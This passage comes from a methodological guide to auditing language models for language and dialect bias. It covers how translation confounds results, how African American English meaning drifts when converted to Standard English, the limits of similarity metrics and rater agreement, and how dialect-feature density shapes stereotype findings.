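|---|---|---|
| Written in English, professionally translated into Spanish | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Written in Spanish, professionally translated into English | 77.5% | 81.0% |

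The Spanish-born items were harder overall, so only the differences within a row matter. In both rows the model did better in the language in which people had written the items, even when this was Spanish and all its training for the task was in English. If *L* is the advantage of English and *T* the advantage of original text, and if the two simply add up and are equal in both sets, then

$$L + T = 5.0, \qquad L - T = -3.5$$

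which gives *L* = 0.75 and *T* = 4.25. On these assumptions, most of the gap that researchers had attributed to language came from translation. A machine-translated English version scored 78.5%, one point higher than the professional one, so translation quality alone does not determine the score.

XLM-R is an old model, and newer ones probably depend less on shared words, so the sizes are out of date. The method is still useful because an auditor who can collect requests in both languages and translate each set into the other can estimate *L* and *T* separately. Artetxe and colleagues also suggest starting from a third language, so that both the English and the Spanish are translations.

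More recent comparisons show that better translation can lower a score. On MMLU questions that require cultural knowledge, Singh and colleagues found that models generally did better on human than on machine translations in French, but in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine translations. The team's explanation is that much of the Yoruba these models learned from was itself machine-translated. This is plausible, though nobody outside the companies can check the training data. If it is right, an audit using machine-translated Yoruba could overstate how well a model works for people who write Yoruba themselves.

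The choice of translation may reverse a particular finding even when it barely affects the average score. *Comparing Human and Machine Translations of Generative Language Model Evaluation Datasets* (Bijl de Vroe, Stampoulidis et al., 2025) compared two Finnish versions of a science test and judged machine translation adequate for this test, because the scores were fairly close and larger models stayed ahead of smaller ones. But whether models did better before or after training for chat depended on which version was used. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) found that translation errors were associated with measurable drops in accuracy, even after controlling for flaws in the English originals and for whether models answered the English question correctly.

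These studies all measure accuracy. Moral verdicts and loan decisions may be more sensitive to wording, because tone and sympathy are legitimate parts of the judgement.

### Moral and political judgements

Li and colleagues took 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. DeepSeek-R1 translated the posts into Chinese, and 13 models judged them in both languages. On average, the models blamed the writer 5.6 percentage points less often in Chinese. When the researchers used Google Translate instead, the difference shrank to 2.6 points.

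This is weaker evidence than they suggest that the effect does not depend on one translation model. The shift fell by more than half when the translator changed, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 0 to 7.4 points. The data are therefore consistent with the original translator having caused none of the shift or all of it. DeepSeek was told to adapt the stories, and its adaptations may have made some writers more sympathetic.

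Another of their arguments compares the wrong quantities. They rated the moral content of each story in both languages, found that translation shifted these ratings by less than 0.025 standard deviations, and contrasted this with effects above 1.6. But 1.6 is the gap between the models' verdicts and those of human readers. The effect of language is 0.64, measured against variation between models, not between stories. The ratings suggest that the translations kept most of the moral content, but they cannot rule out a shift of a few points in the verdicts.

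The audit by Li and colleagues usefully separates the language of the story from the language in which the model reasons, whereas an ordinary audit changes both at once. It tested nine models in all four combinations of story and reasoning language, using English and Chinese. On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of blaming verdicts by an average of 7.2 points, while changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5. The ratio was similar when Google Translate produced the translations. Random variation inflates both averages because they ignore the direction of each change, but it is unlikely to explain why the first is about twice the second.

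The effect of the story's language depends on the language of the reasoning. Grok 4 blamed the writer in 34% of cases when everything was in English. A Chinese story alone raised this to 48%, and Chinese reasoning alone raised it to 54%, but both together lowered it to 29%. Mixing languages seems to have an effect of its own. Some models also kept reasoning in Chinese when instructed to use English, so some cases labeled as English reasoning actually used Chinese. An auditor should copy the setup of the real service. For example, if a bank's system has English instructions and writes its assessments in English, only the customer's message should change language.

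Political questionnaires appear to be less sensitive to the choice of translator. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the 62-statement Political Compass questionnaire in its official English, Spanish and French versions, then repeated it with machine translations that differed substantially from the official ones. Of 13 clear shifts between languages, 12 kept their direction and remained clear. The models answered the two versions in separate sessions, so the comparison cannot cleanly separate the effect of translation from the effect of language. Still, it is good evidence that those 12 shifts do not depend on one set of wordings. A translator has fewer chances to change how a writer comes across in short, impersonal statements in widely used languages than in a Reddit story.

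Small effects need more care than large ones. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), an audit of relationship advice in 12 languages, repeated its analysis using only the best 4,015 of its 7,200 translations. The main differences, in how often models suggested confrontation or redirection, kept the same direction in all 12 languages. A smaller difference, in how often they suggested disengaging, was less stable.

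A shift that persists when the translator changes does not prove that a model adopts the values of the people who speak the language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgements with those of human respondents and found that they matched only partially and inconsistently. A model that is more lenient in Chinese may have learned a pattern from Chinese text on the internet, or may reason less thoroughly in Chinese. Li and colleagues note that its Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as its English reasoning.

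### A four-way design

An auditor who cannot commission texts in both languages can still learn a lot by adding two more versions of each text to the usual original and machine translation. In a hypothetical audit of 1,000 loan applications, the model approves 62% of the original English applications, 58% after a machine has translated them into Spanish and back into English, 49% in machine-translated Spanish, and 53% in human-translated Spanish.

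| Comparison | Gap in points | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original English and machine Spanish (62 − 49) | 13 | The result a simple audit would report |
| Original English and round-trip English (62 − 58) | 4 | The effect of machine translation with the language unchanged |
| Round-trip English and machine Spanish (58 − 49) | 9 | The difference between languages when both texts are machine-made |
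| Human and machine Spanish (53 − 49) | 4 | How much a better translation recovers |
| Original English and human Spanish (62 − 53) | 9 | The gap that remains with a good translation |

Both methods attribute about 4 points to machine translation, leaving about 9. Real results will rarely agree this closely. Round-trip translation may overstate the effect because the text is translated twice, or understate it because some changes disappear in the translation back to English. For example, *tú* and *usted* both become "you", and "casado" becomes "married", so testing the round-trip English cannot reveal a penalty for formality or gender in the Spanish text. If the two estimates of the translation effect were 1 and 8 points instead, the auditor should look for problems of this kind.

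The auditor's analysis also has to account for the same application appearing in all four versions. If each version had 1,000 separate applications, a 4-point gap between two versions would have a margin of error of about 4.3 points. If the same 1,000 applications appear in both versions, and 7% change from approval to refusal while 3% change the other way, the gap is still 4 points but the margin is about 1.9 points.

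The last 9 points combine any prejudice the model has against Spanish with the effects of its competence in the language and of whatever the human translator changed. A model that reads Spanish less well may overlook a second income or misunderstand why a payment was late, and then refuse out of caution, even if it has no negative associations with Spanish speakers.

Two extra tests can help distinguish poor comprehension from bias. The auditor can ask the model to extract the income, debts and purpose from each application, then recalculate the gap using only the applications it understood correctly in both languages. If the gap shrinks from 9 points to 3, poor comprehension probably explains much of it. The auditor can also include applications that the bank's written rules clearly approve or clearly reject. A model that makes random mistakes in Spanish will approve fewer of the good applications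 and more of the bad ones, while a model that is biased against Spanish will approve fewer of both. A model that becomes cautious when it is unsure will also approve fewer of both, so this test can reveal a competence problem but cannot prove bias.

A model might refuse a Spanish-speaking applicant because it understands Spanish poorly or because it is biased against applications in Spanish. The refusal is the same for the applicant, but the fix depends on the cause. A model with better Spanish may solve a comprehension problem. If the cause is bias, better Spanish might not narrow the gap, and the bank would have to stop the model from using the language of an application in its decision.

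## Checking that the two versions mean the same

A translator can turn an AAE message into fluent SAE, keep every name and number, and still change the meaning. This often happens when AAE grammar makes a distinction that written SAE does not, or when the same words mean different things in the two varieties.

### Where meaning slips

Habitual "be" is the best-known case. Replacing it with "is" makes a habit sound like a single occasion, which can change how a person comes across. *Uses of the habitual marker*, an entry in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures, explains "She be telling people she eight" as "She is always telling people she is eight". "She is telling people she is eight" could describe a joke she made once.

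"Been" is harder because speakers distinguish two forms by stress, which ordinary spelling does not show. Linguists write the stressed form as BIN. According to *African American English*, a survey chapter in the same atlas, "Sue BIN singing" means that she started a long time ago and still sings, while "Sue BIN sung" means that she sang a long time ago. Beyer, Edwards and Fuller (2015), in *Misinterpretation of African American English BIN by adult speakers*, found that speakers of both AAE and SAE could hear and produce the difference, but only the AAE speakers correctly took BIN to refer to the remote past. Explaining the rule may not be enough. In *AAVE stressed BEEN interpretation*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, a teacher reports that 14 of 40 students in a grammar class still thought, after hearing the explanation, that "She BEEN married" meant she was no longer married.

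"Done" marks something as completed, so "Bruce done left" means he has already left. The AAE program by Ziems and colleagues chooses between "done" and "been" with equal probability. It can therefore turn "I ate yesterday" into "I been ate yesterday", which puts yesterday's meal in the distant past if the reader stresses "been".

AAE can also mark one negation in several places. "No game don't last all night" means that no game lasts all night, but a translator who lets the two negatives cancel out will write that every game lasts all night. Speakers can also say "Don't no game last all night", which begins like a question or an order but is a statement with the same meaning.

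Translation can turn questions and instructions into statements. AAE speakers can ask "He in your group?" without "is", so if the writer leaves out the question mark, a translator may produce "He is in your group." "Stay" can mark a habit, as in "Sue stay at the mall", which means she goes there often. In a tweet with no subject, "stay at the mall" could be advice or a description of the writer's own habit. The SAE version of the "die real slow" tweet lost an instruction in this way.

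### Comparing numbers, names and negations

The easiest check is a program that lists the numbers, names and negatives in both versions and flags any differences. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind on 14,440 requests for medical, salary and legal advice that GPT-5 nano had translated into AAE. The translations kept every number and were nearly the same length as the originals. The only systematic difference was in place names, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago.

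The requests were assembled from 546 translated parts, so one AAE speaker could check all the wording by reading the parts. The speaker corrected two. This works well for templated text, but a mistake that the speaker misses will recur in every request that uses the part. One translation turns "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" into "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days". Since "done" marks completion, some readers may think the weight loss is over, which matters because the next sentence asks whether to see a doctor. The speaker accepted this translation, and a second speaker might too. A program can't detect the possible change in meaning, because "two days" appears in both versions.

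Negatives need a different rule from numbers. "I don't never have no problems" has three negative words, and its SAE equivalent, "I don't ever have any problems", has one. The program should therefore check whether each clause is negated rather than count the negative words. It will still miss changes in what the negation applies to, just as a comparison of numbers misses the difference between "15 boxes" and "15 more boxes".

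### Similarity scores

A similarity score estimates how close two texts are in meaning. For BERTScore, one of the most common, a language model first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The program then finds the closest match for every word in the other text. If the first text has vectors $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and the second has $y_1, \dots, y_n$, all scaled to length 1, then

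$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Because the score averages over words, it can miss an error that reverses a sentence's meaning. If a translator drops "not" from a 20-word sentence, the other 19 words still match closely, so the score barely changes.

Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, measured this with 373 sentences from two Quebec statutes, each altered by one small edit that changed its legal force. One such edit replaced *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). On a scale where identical sentences scored 1.00 and unrelated ones averaged 0.19, a version of BERTScore gave the altered sentences 0.98. The edit therefore used only about 2% of the distance between identical and unrelated:

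$$\frac{1 - 0.982}{1 - 0.193} \approx 0.022$$

None of the seven BERTScore and sentence-vector measures reached 4%. An *entailment model*, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, reached 67% when Baral ran it in both directions. It is better at catching reversals, but it gave identical sentences an average score of only 0.78, so a strict cut-off would reject many sound pairs. Baral also notes that developers train these models on contrasts very similar to the edits in the test. The models may do worse on AAE, where two negatives do not cancel each other out.

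A prompted language model can also compare meanings, but its judgments depend on the instructions. Under a rubric that deducted a point for each legal error, DeepSeek gave the altered sentences an average of 6.7 out of 10. It penalized the alterations much more heavily when Baral simplified the instructions. For pairs, the auditor should ask the model whether the two versions mean the same and treat a "no" as a failure, even if only a few words differ.

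Dialect creates the opposite problem, because a score can fall when only the spelling or grammar has changed. In *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023) proposed a test for this. A good measure should rate "She ain't finna go" as closer to "She is not about to go" than "She is about to go", which has the opposite meaning. They found that the leading measures of the time were not robust to dialect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects without Standard Orthography* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for Swiss German, which has no standard spelling. The measures were especially unreliable for single segments of text, which an auditor would need to score when deciding which pairs to discard. A high cut-off may therefore remove sound pairs with many dialect features and keep faulty ones that share most of their words.

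Two versions can also mean the same simply because the program changed very little. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool that rewords prompts, used a language model to judge whether 313 pairs still meant the same and separately measured how much of the wording had changed. An auditor should report both figures, because a high rate of "same meaning" shows little if the program left most sentences alone.

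### Back-translation and REAL-AAE

*Back-translation* is the round trip used for the loan applications, here from AAE into SAE and back. The auditor compares the original with the returned text, and a similarity score is somewhat more meaningful because both are in the same dialect. But this comparison leaves out the SAE version, which the audit will use.

Back-translation can hide an error. Suppose a system turns "She be working late" into "She is working late", and then back into "She be working late" because it associates "be" with AAE. The returned text matches the original, but the SAE version no longer means that she usually works late. Back-translation can also suggest an error where there is none. If "finna" becomes "about to" and returns as "gonna", the SAE version was fine and the difference came from translating it back.

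*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* is the largest test of this method on AAE. The team had Gemini 3 Flash translate 17,495 tweets of at least ten words into SAE and back, and kept 17,479 sets of three texts. The model's safety filter caused most of the 16 failures. The average BERTScore was 0.95, but this compares each tweet with its back-translation, so it is weak evidence about the SAE versions. The team published no scores for unrelated tweets or tweets with a reversed meaning, and Baral's results suggest that a reversed tweet might score nearly as high.

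Using one model to translate a text and then translate it back makes the check easier to pass, because the tendency that causes an error can also reverse it. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, found a related problem in Korean. Han trained models on artificial dialect and measured how much of the benefit of real dialect data this provided. The result was 91.8% on a score based on a list of dialect words, but the rules that generated the artificial text could produce every word on that list. When Han withheld a fifth of the words from the rules and scored only those, the figure fell to 8.1%, while three independent measures did not fall. Han measured dialect rather than meaning, but a similar overlap between generating text and checking it can inflate a test of meaning too. A different system should therefore do the return translation,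 and a third should compare the results.

The REAL-AAE team also ran a sentiment classifier on the tweets and their SAE versions. In its published counts, the label changed in 18.6% of pairs. The classifier rated 19.4% of the AAE tweets as positive, compared with 25.4% of the SAE versions. Gemini may have made the tweets more positive, or the classifier may rate AAE as more negative than it is, which is the kind of bias an audit is supposed to detect. Researchers therefore can't use a sentiment classifier to validate a pair unless someone has shown that it treats the two dialects alike.

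### Judgement by speakers

The most expensive check is to have speakers of both varieties read the pairs. Professional experience with spoken English is not a substitute for knowing both varieties. According to Language Jones' *Testifying While Black*, a summary of a study of court reporters, reporters certified as 95% accurate transcribed only 59.5% of AAE sentences correctly. In 31% of cases, the transcription changed who did something, or what, when or where it happened. When asked to paraphrase what they had heard, the reporters failed 77% of the time.

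Three AAE speakers on the REAL-AAE team each read 2,000 items and chose whether the SAE version had the same meaning, partly the same meaning or a changed meaning. The paper reports "91.3% semantic agreement", which is the share of pairs on which all three judges gave the same answer, including any that all three thought had changed. The share that all three judged to have the same meaning could therefore be lower, but the team did not publish it.

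They did publish a second statistic, Gwet's AC1, which corrects for agreement by chance. AC1 and the better-known *kappa* have the same form:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_o$ is the observed agreement, averaged over every two judges, and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate $A_e$. If $\pi_k$ is the share of all answers that fall in category *k*, and there are *K* categories, then

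$$A_e^{\text{kappa}} = \sum_k \pi_k^2, \qquad A_e^{\text{AC1}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

Suppose two judges each mark 95 of 100 pairs as "same" and 5 as "changed", but choose different pairs as changed. They agree on 90 pairs. Under kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05, as if the judges were guessing. Under AC1, it is 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.89. REAL-AAE prefers AC1 because one answer was much more common than the others on several of its questions, as "same" is here.

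Their reason is sound, but the low kappa in this example reflects a real problem. The two judges never agreed that a pair was faulty, and the check is meant to find faulty pairs. An auditor should therefore publish the full counts, including how many of the pairs rejected by one judge were also rejected by another.

AC1 depends on how often the judges used each answer, so it might seem possible to work backwards to the missing share. The published figures do not allow this. If all three judges agree on 91.3% of pairs, $A_o$ is at least 0.913. With three possible answers, AC1's $A_e$ is at most one third, so AC1 must be at least

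$$\frac{0.913 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.87$$

The paper gives an AC1 of 0.86. AC1 would be as low as 0.87 only if the judges had used all three answers equally often, and it would be above 0.9 if most answers had been "same meaning". One of the two figures is probably wrong, or the team used a different formula. The share of sound pairs in REAL-AAE is therefore unknown, though most pairs likely passed, given the remark that one answer was dominant.

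Other projects give a rough idea of how many errors to expect. Native speakers rejected about 10% of the sampled tweet pairs that Groenwold and colleagues collected, while the speaker who checked the templated advice requests corrected 0.4% of the parts. Meaning probably drifts most often in texts with many dialect features. When Deas and colleagues had GPT-4 translate between AAE and standard English, the performance gap between the two varieties was largest on tweets, which had many distinctive AAE features, and among the smallest on focus group transcripts, which had few. An auditor who checks only a sample should include plenty of texts with many dialect features.

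Speakers can make mistakes too. A judge who sees both versions at once may use the SAE sentence to interpret an ambiguous "been" that could have meant something else. It is better to show the judge the AAE text alone first and have them write down what it means, including who did what and when, and whether it is a question, an instruction or a statement. The judge can then see the SAE version. This takes longer, so an auditor might do it for a few hundred pairs and use the quicker question for the rest.

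### Filtering by the model's own answers

The REAL-AAE team tried to remove the effect of drift from their results with a statistic called cDGI, for conditional Dialect Group Invariance. They had six models label each text as positive, negative or neutral. The unconditioned version, DGI, is the share of pairs in which a model gives the AAE and SAE texts the same label. The conditional version is

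$$\text{cDGI} = \Pr(y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{SAE}} \mid y_{\text{AAE}} = y_{\text{back}})$$

where *y* is the model's label and "back" is the back-translated AAE text. It counts only tweets whose label survived the round trip, and only those whose back-translation most of the judges found natural.

The last column below, which is not in the paper, is the share of tweets for which all three labels matched, divided by the paper's value of cDGI without the naturalness filter. This assumes that both figures cover the same tweets.

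| Model | DGI | cDGI | Same label for both AAE texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.849 | 0.866 | about 0.95 |
| Phi-4 | 0.814 | 0.827 | about 0.94 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.795 | 0.815 | about 0.91 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.780 | 0.792 | about 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.491 | 0.583 | about 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.468 | 0.525 | about 0.50 |

Conditioning raised agreement by only 1 to 9 points. This result does not establish either of the team's conclusions, that drift explains a small part of the disagreement and that most of the rest reflects dialect.

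Selecting tweets by the model's own stable answers favours tweets that are easy to label. Suppose a model always labels 50 clear tweets correctly, but picks one of two labels at random for each version of 50 ambiguous ones. If no meaning has drifted and the model ignores dialect, DGI is 0.75. The filter keeps all the clear tweets but only about half of the ambiguous ones, which raises the measured agreement to 0.83. The rise from DGI to cDGI is therefore not a measure of drift. The filter also misses some drift, since a tweet about being "finna go to sleep" and one about "finally going to sleep" can easily get the same label even though they mean different things.

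All of the remaining disagreement in the example is random, which shows that such disagreement need not come from dialect. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. They changed their labels between two AAE versions of a tweet about as often as between AAE and SAE, so their low scores are poor evidence of a reaction to dialect. The other four models changed their labels much less often between two AAE versions than between AAE and SAE. Something in the SAE versions did affect them, but it could be dialect, formality or a change in meaning.

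The judges had already recorded whether each SAE version in their sample kept the meaning of the tweet, so the team could have calculated agreement on only those pairs that passed. This filter would have been better because it would not depend on the model under test, and every model would be evaluated on the same tweets.

### A worst-case bound

Even without knowing which pairs have drifted, an auditor can work out how much damage they could do. Suppose a model rejects job applicants 8.5 percentage points more often when they write in AAE, and speakers estimate that 5% of the pairs have drifted. Let *G* be the measured gap, *d* the share of drifted pairs, *S* the gap in the sound pairs and *B* the gap in the drifted ones. Then

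$$G = (1-d)S + dB$$

The most extreme values of *B* are 1, where the model rejects every AAE version and accepts every SAE version of the drifted pairs, and −1, where it does the reverse. Solving for *S* gives

$$\frac{G-d}{1-d} \;\le\; S \;\le\; \frac{G+d}{1-d}$$

With *G* at 0.085 and *d* at 0.05, the gap in the sound pairs lies between about 3.7 and 14.2 points. Even if drift distorted the measured gap as much as possible, the model still treats the AAE versions worse in the sound pairs. If 10% of the pairs had drifted, the range would run from −1.7 to 20.6 points, and the sound pairs might show no penalty. The range excludes zero only when *d* is smaller than *G*.

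The lower limit on the gap therefore depends on how many pairs speakers check. If they find 10 faulty pairs in a random sample of 200, the estimate is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be as high as 9%, which would put the lower limit just below zero. If they find 100 in 2,000, the plausible maximum is about 6%, and the lower limit stays at 2.7 points. These limits do not include sampling error in the gap itself.

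The auditor can often narrow the range by counting how often the decision changed in each direction. Suppose the 8.5-point gap comes from the model rejecting only the AAE version in 12% of pairs and only the SAE version in 3.5%. At most 3.5% of pairs can then have offset a larger penalty, so with 5% drift the upper limit falls from 14.2 to 12.6 points. Removing the pairs that speakers identified as faulty helps more, because only the unchecked pairs and the speakers' own mistakes remain uncertain.

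The calculation works for yes-or-no decisions and, after rescaling, for ratings with a fixed range. It does not work for the log probability ratios used in matched-guise probing, because these have no upper limit and a single badly translated pair could in principle account for the whole average.

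## Checking that the dialect is natural and not stereotyped

Two versions can have the same meaning and still make a poor pair, because no speaker of the dialect would have written one of them. Take this invented line from a maths exam:

*The baker finna open, she done baked 40 loaves, and don't nobody be buying more than two.*

In SAE, the line would be "The baker is about to open, she has already baked 40 loaves, and nobody usually buys more than two." Linguists describe every construction in the line as grammatical in AAE: the missing "is", "finna", "done", the negated opening "don't nobody" and habitual "be". But five features in 17 words is a lot, and exam questions are among the more formal kinds of writing. An AAE speaker might say this to a friend as a joke about the bakery, but probably wouldn't print it in an exam.

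A natural guise needs dialect features that are grammatical, a realistic number of them, and a style that suits the situation. The high accuracy figures for Multi-VALUE's rules cover only grammar. The number of features must also be realistic across the whole set of texts. People occasionally write a sentence with five features, but a set of a thousand such sentences would be unrealistic.

### How often the features occur

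Fitton, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Language Variation in the Writing of African American Students*, describe two common measures of feature density:

$$D_{\text{word}} = \frac{\text{dialect features}}{\text{words}}, \qquad D_{\text{utt}} = \frac{\text{utterances with at least one feature}}{\text{utterances}}$$

An auditor needs to measure both the number of dialect features per word and the share of messages that contain at least one feature. Suppose ten messages of ten words each contain ten features in total. The number of features per word is 0.1 whether each message has one feature or one message has all ten, but the share of messages with a feature is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

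For AAE, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* gives rates for seven features in two large collections of human language. One is the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a set of transcribed interviews, and the other is TwitterAAE. These are the rates for five of the features, per 10,000 sentences:

| Feature | Interviews | Tweets |
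|---|---|---|
| Multiple negation ("don't have no") | 515 | 250 |
| Missing "is" or "are" | 355 | 255 |
| "Ain't" | 85 | 242 |
| Habitual "be" | 30 | 44 |
| "Done" for a completed action | 11 | 14 |

Adding the rates of all seven features shows that at most about 10% of the interview sentences and 8% of the tweet sentences contained any of them. If the features occurred independently, only about one interview sentence in 30,000 would contain three. They do cluster, since "ain't" often comes with a second negative, but a set of guises in which most sentences have three or more features is still far from how these people spoke or wrote.

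The comparison also depends on whether features are counted per sentence or per word, because the interview sentences are about 1.7 times as long as those in the tweets. Multiple negation looks twice as common in interviews as in tweets when counted per sentence, but the two rates are fairly close per word. "Ain't" is about three times as common in tweets as in interviews per sentence, and about five times as common per word.

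These rates are a useful rough guide, but an auditor should recount the features before calibrating a generator to the published rates. Another table in the paper gives about 2.8 cases of multiple negation per 100 words for samples of the same interviews. At roughly 12 words per sentence, the main table's rate is about 0.4 per 100 words, so at least one of the tables probably has the wrong units.

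### Choosing a corpus and counting

The corpus should come from the situation that the audit concerns. Fitton and colleagues review evidence that children who speak AAE generally use fewer of its features in writing than in speech, and that the reduction is clearest for stigmatised forms such as "ain't", multiple negation and habitual "be". In one study they cite, the drop from speech to writing was significant for eighth graders but not for third graders. Children also used the features at different rates when telling a story than when chatting with a white clinician. Tweets are therefore a poor baseline for loan applications, and interviews may be too. If no suitable corpus exists, a few hundred real messages to a similar service would be more useful than a million tweets.

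Speech is also an imperfect baseline for text because most of what makes it sound like AAE is pronunciation. *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) cites hand counts of 150 AAE utterances, which averaged 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features. A generator that uses grammar alone to make text as recognisable as speech will therefore include more AAE grammar than speakers use.

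Formal source texts also offer fewer places for conversational features. In a study of Korean dialects, Han took dialect words from recorded conversations and tried to insert them into written prose. The rules applied at only 39% of the rate in real dialect data. When Han asked for colloquial source sentences instead, the figure rose to about 80%. An auditor who adds these features to a formal text until they are as frequent as in conversation will get something like the exam question about the baker.

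Counting features by hand is slow, but automatic counts can mislead. The seven-feature study reports 99% accuracy for its detector of habitual "be". Only about 0.3% of the interview sentences contained this feature, so a program that never detected it would be 99.7% accurate on a typical sample. *Precision*, the share of detections that are correct, is more informative. When De Timmerman and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and GPT-4.1 mini to find verbs missing a third-person "-s", their precision was 0.22 and 0.23, so more than three quarters of the detections were wrong. Omissions are often hard to detect. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020), which tested detectors for Indian English, also found this with dropped objects and prepositions.

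Running the same detector on real and generated texts does not cancel its errors. Suppose it finds every real case of a feature but also wrongly flags 3% of the sentences that lack it. If 1% of real sentences and 10% of generated ones contain the feature, the detector will report about 4% and 13%. The generated text will seem to have about three times the normal density when it has ten times. People who know the dialect should check a sample of flagged and unflagged sentences from each set.

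A model can use a dialect feature as often as people do but still use it unnaturally. GPT-4o mini left out "is" or "are" in 254.8 of every 10,000 sentences in its imitation tweets, almost exactly the human rate of 254.6. But the study's breakdown by subject shows no cases after "he" or "she", where people left the verb out about 3% of the time. The breakdown also lists "me" as a common subject, which suggests that the detector was counting ordinary phrases like "made me happy". The matching totals are therefore weak evidence that the model used the feature as speakers do.

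A density score also can't distinguish a speaker from someone mocking one. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared its scores for tweets in Southern California with census data and found a correlation of 0.68 with a neighbourhood's share of African American residents, which is decent evidence that the score tracks where people use AAE. But a parody that crammed in every feature would score higher than most of the real tweets.

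### Density changes the audit's result

Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of density directly. They used VALUE, the earlier program with 11 AAE rules, to insert features into sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose published in 1961. They sampled 100 sentences with one feature and 100 with at least three, all 10 to 15 words long, though the cut-off is unclear because the paper's captions use "more than three". For each set, they measured how much more strongly the models associated the AAE versions than the SAE versions with the stereotypes of African Americans recorded in 1933.

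This stereotype score averaged 0.029 for the sentences with one feature and 0.069 for those with three or more. It rose in every model they tested, from 0.072 to 0.174 in GPT-3.5 and from 0.017 to 0.032 in T5, an older Google model. They left out GPT-4 because its interface did not provide all the probabilities they needed.

A setting in the generator can therefore change an audit's result while the audited model stays the same. If a share *h* of the guises have high density and the rest have one feature, the average score is

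$$0.029 + 0.040h$$

The score rises from 0.033 when 10% of the guises are high-density to 0.061 when 80% are, and a reader would conclude that the model is nearly twice as prejudiced.

The experiment compared different sentences, and sentences that can take three dialect features may differ in other ways from those that can take only one. The kind of feature also matters. When Hofmann and colleagues tested features singly in short phrases, habitual "be" scored 0.111, "finna" 0.070 and a missing third-person "-s" only 0.013. Two generators could therefore insert the same number of features and produce very different scores. VALUE has no rule for habitual "be", so its output can be far too dense with features and still lack the one that evoked the strongest stereotypes.

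The dense sentences can still be valid for some purposes. Hofmann and colleagues wanted to know whether dialect features cause a model's reaction, and a stronger reaction to denser features is good evidence that they do. Ziems and colleagues built VALUE to stress-test models and warn that its density "may appear exaggerated". But when an auditor wants to estimate how a model treats actual speakers, the density should match the corpus, including how much it varies between sentences. Han sampled the density of each sentence from real data because a fixed setting would have made the text more uniform than real dialect. Running the audit at a lower and a higher density as well, and publishing all the results, would also show readers how much the findings depend on the choice of density.

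### What to ask speakers

Speakers have to judge whether a text suits its situation, because counts cannot establish this. When Ziems and colleagues began to validate VALUE, their AAE speakers disagreed mostly about what people could say in a given social setting, and much less about grammar, so the researchers asked about the two separately. For grammar, they asked whether the words and their order "make sense". They avoided the word "acceptability" because the speakers associated it with a history of people calling AAE improper. To judge social fit, the speakers helped write a ten-point scale for rating how their community would receive a sentence, from "not very cool" through "a bit sensitive" to "cool".

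Separating the questions was an improvement, but the social scale mixes awkwardness with offence, so an insult might get a low score even if it is natural. The scale also concerns speech, whereas auditors usually need to know what people would type.

In *DiaLLM* (2026), two native speakers of each variety saw pairs of responses and chose the one that "sounds more dialectal". The instructions explained this as closer to how a speaker might naturally respond, but sounding dialectal and sounding natural can conflict. Someone comparing the line about the baker with a lightly marked version could reasonably call the first more dialectal and the second more natural. A generator tuned on such answers will tend towards caricature, which language models already produce when a prompt asks for dialect.

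Raters also need to know who is supposed to be writing to whom. Oh and colleagues showed native speakers pairs of chatbot replies, one with DialectLLM's full set of dialect features for users and the other with its smaller set for chatbots. The speakers preferred the smaller set for a chatbot in 80.65% of cases and the full set in only 4.23%. Their comments indicated that many of the features they rejected would have been natural from a user. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a related finding that AAE speakers rated chatbots lower as the density of AAE in the replies rose. Both results are about chatbot replies, whereas a guise is supposed to come from a person, so they don't mean that a guise should contain little dialect. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* handled context well by showing its raters the interviewer's statement before each response.

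A short questionnaire could ask:

- Do the words and their order make sense in your dialect?
- Could someone who talks like you have typed this message to this service?
- Is there too little dialect, about the right amount, or too much?
- Does it read like someone imitating or making fun of the dialect?
- What would you change?

For the question about the amount of dialect, the auditor should report the share of raters who gave each answer, because an average can hide disagreement. If half the raters say "too little" and half say "too much", the average is "about right".

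Asking raters for open-ended comments often reveals problems that their scores miss. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian raters judged about 84% of machine-written customer service dialogues coherent and gave them an average of 2.1 out of 3 for fluency. But in their comments, they said that the tone was too formal and that some expressions seemed translated from English, and they compared the writing to that of an upper-intermediate learner.

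### Who the judges are and how many

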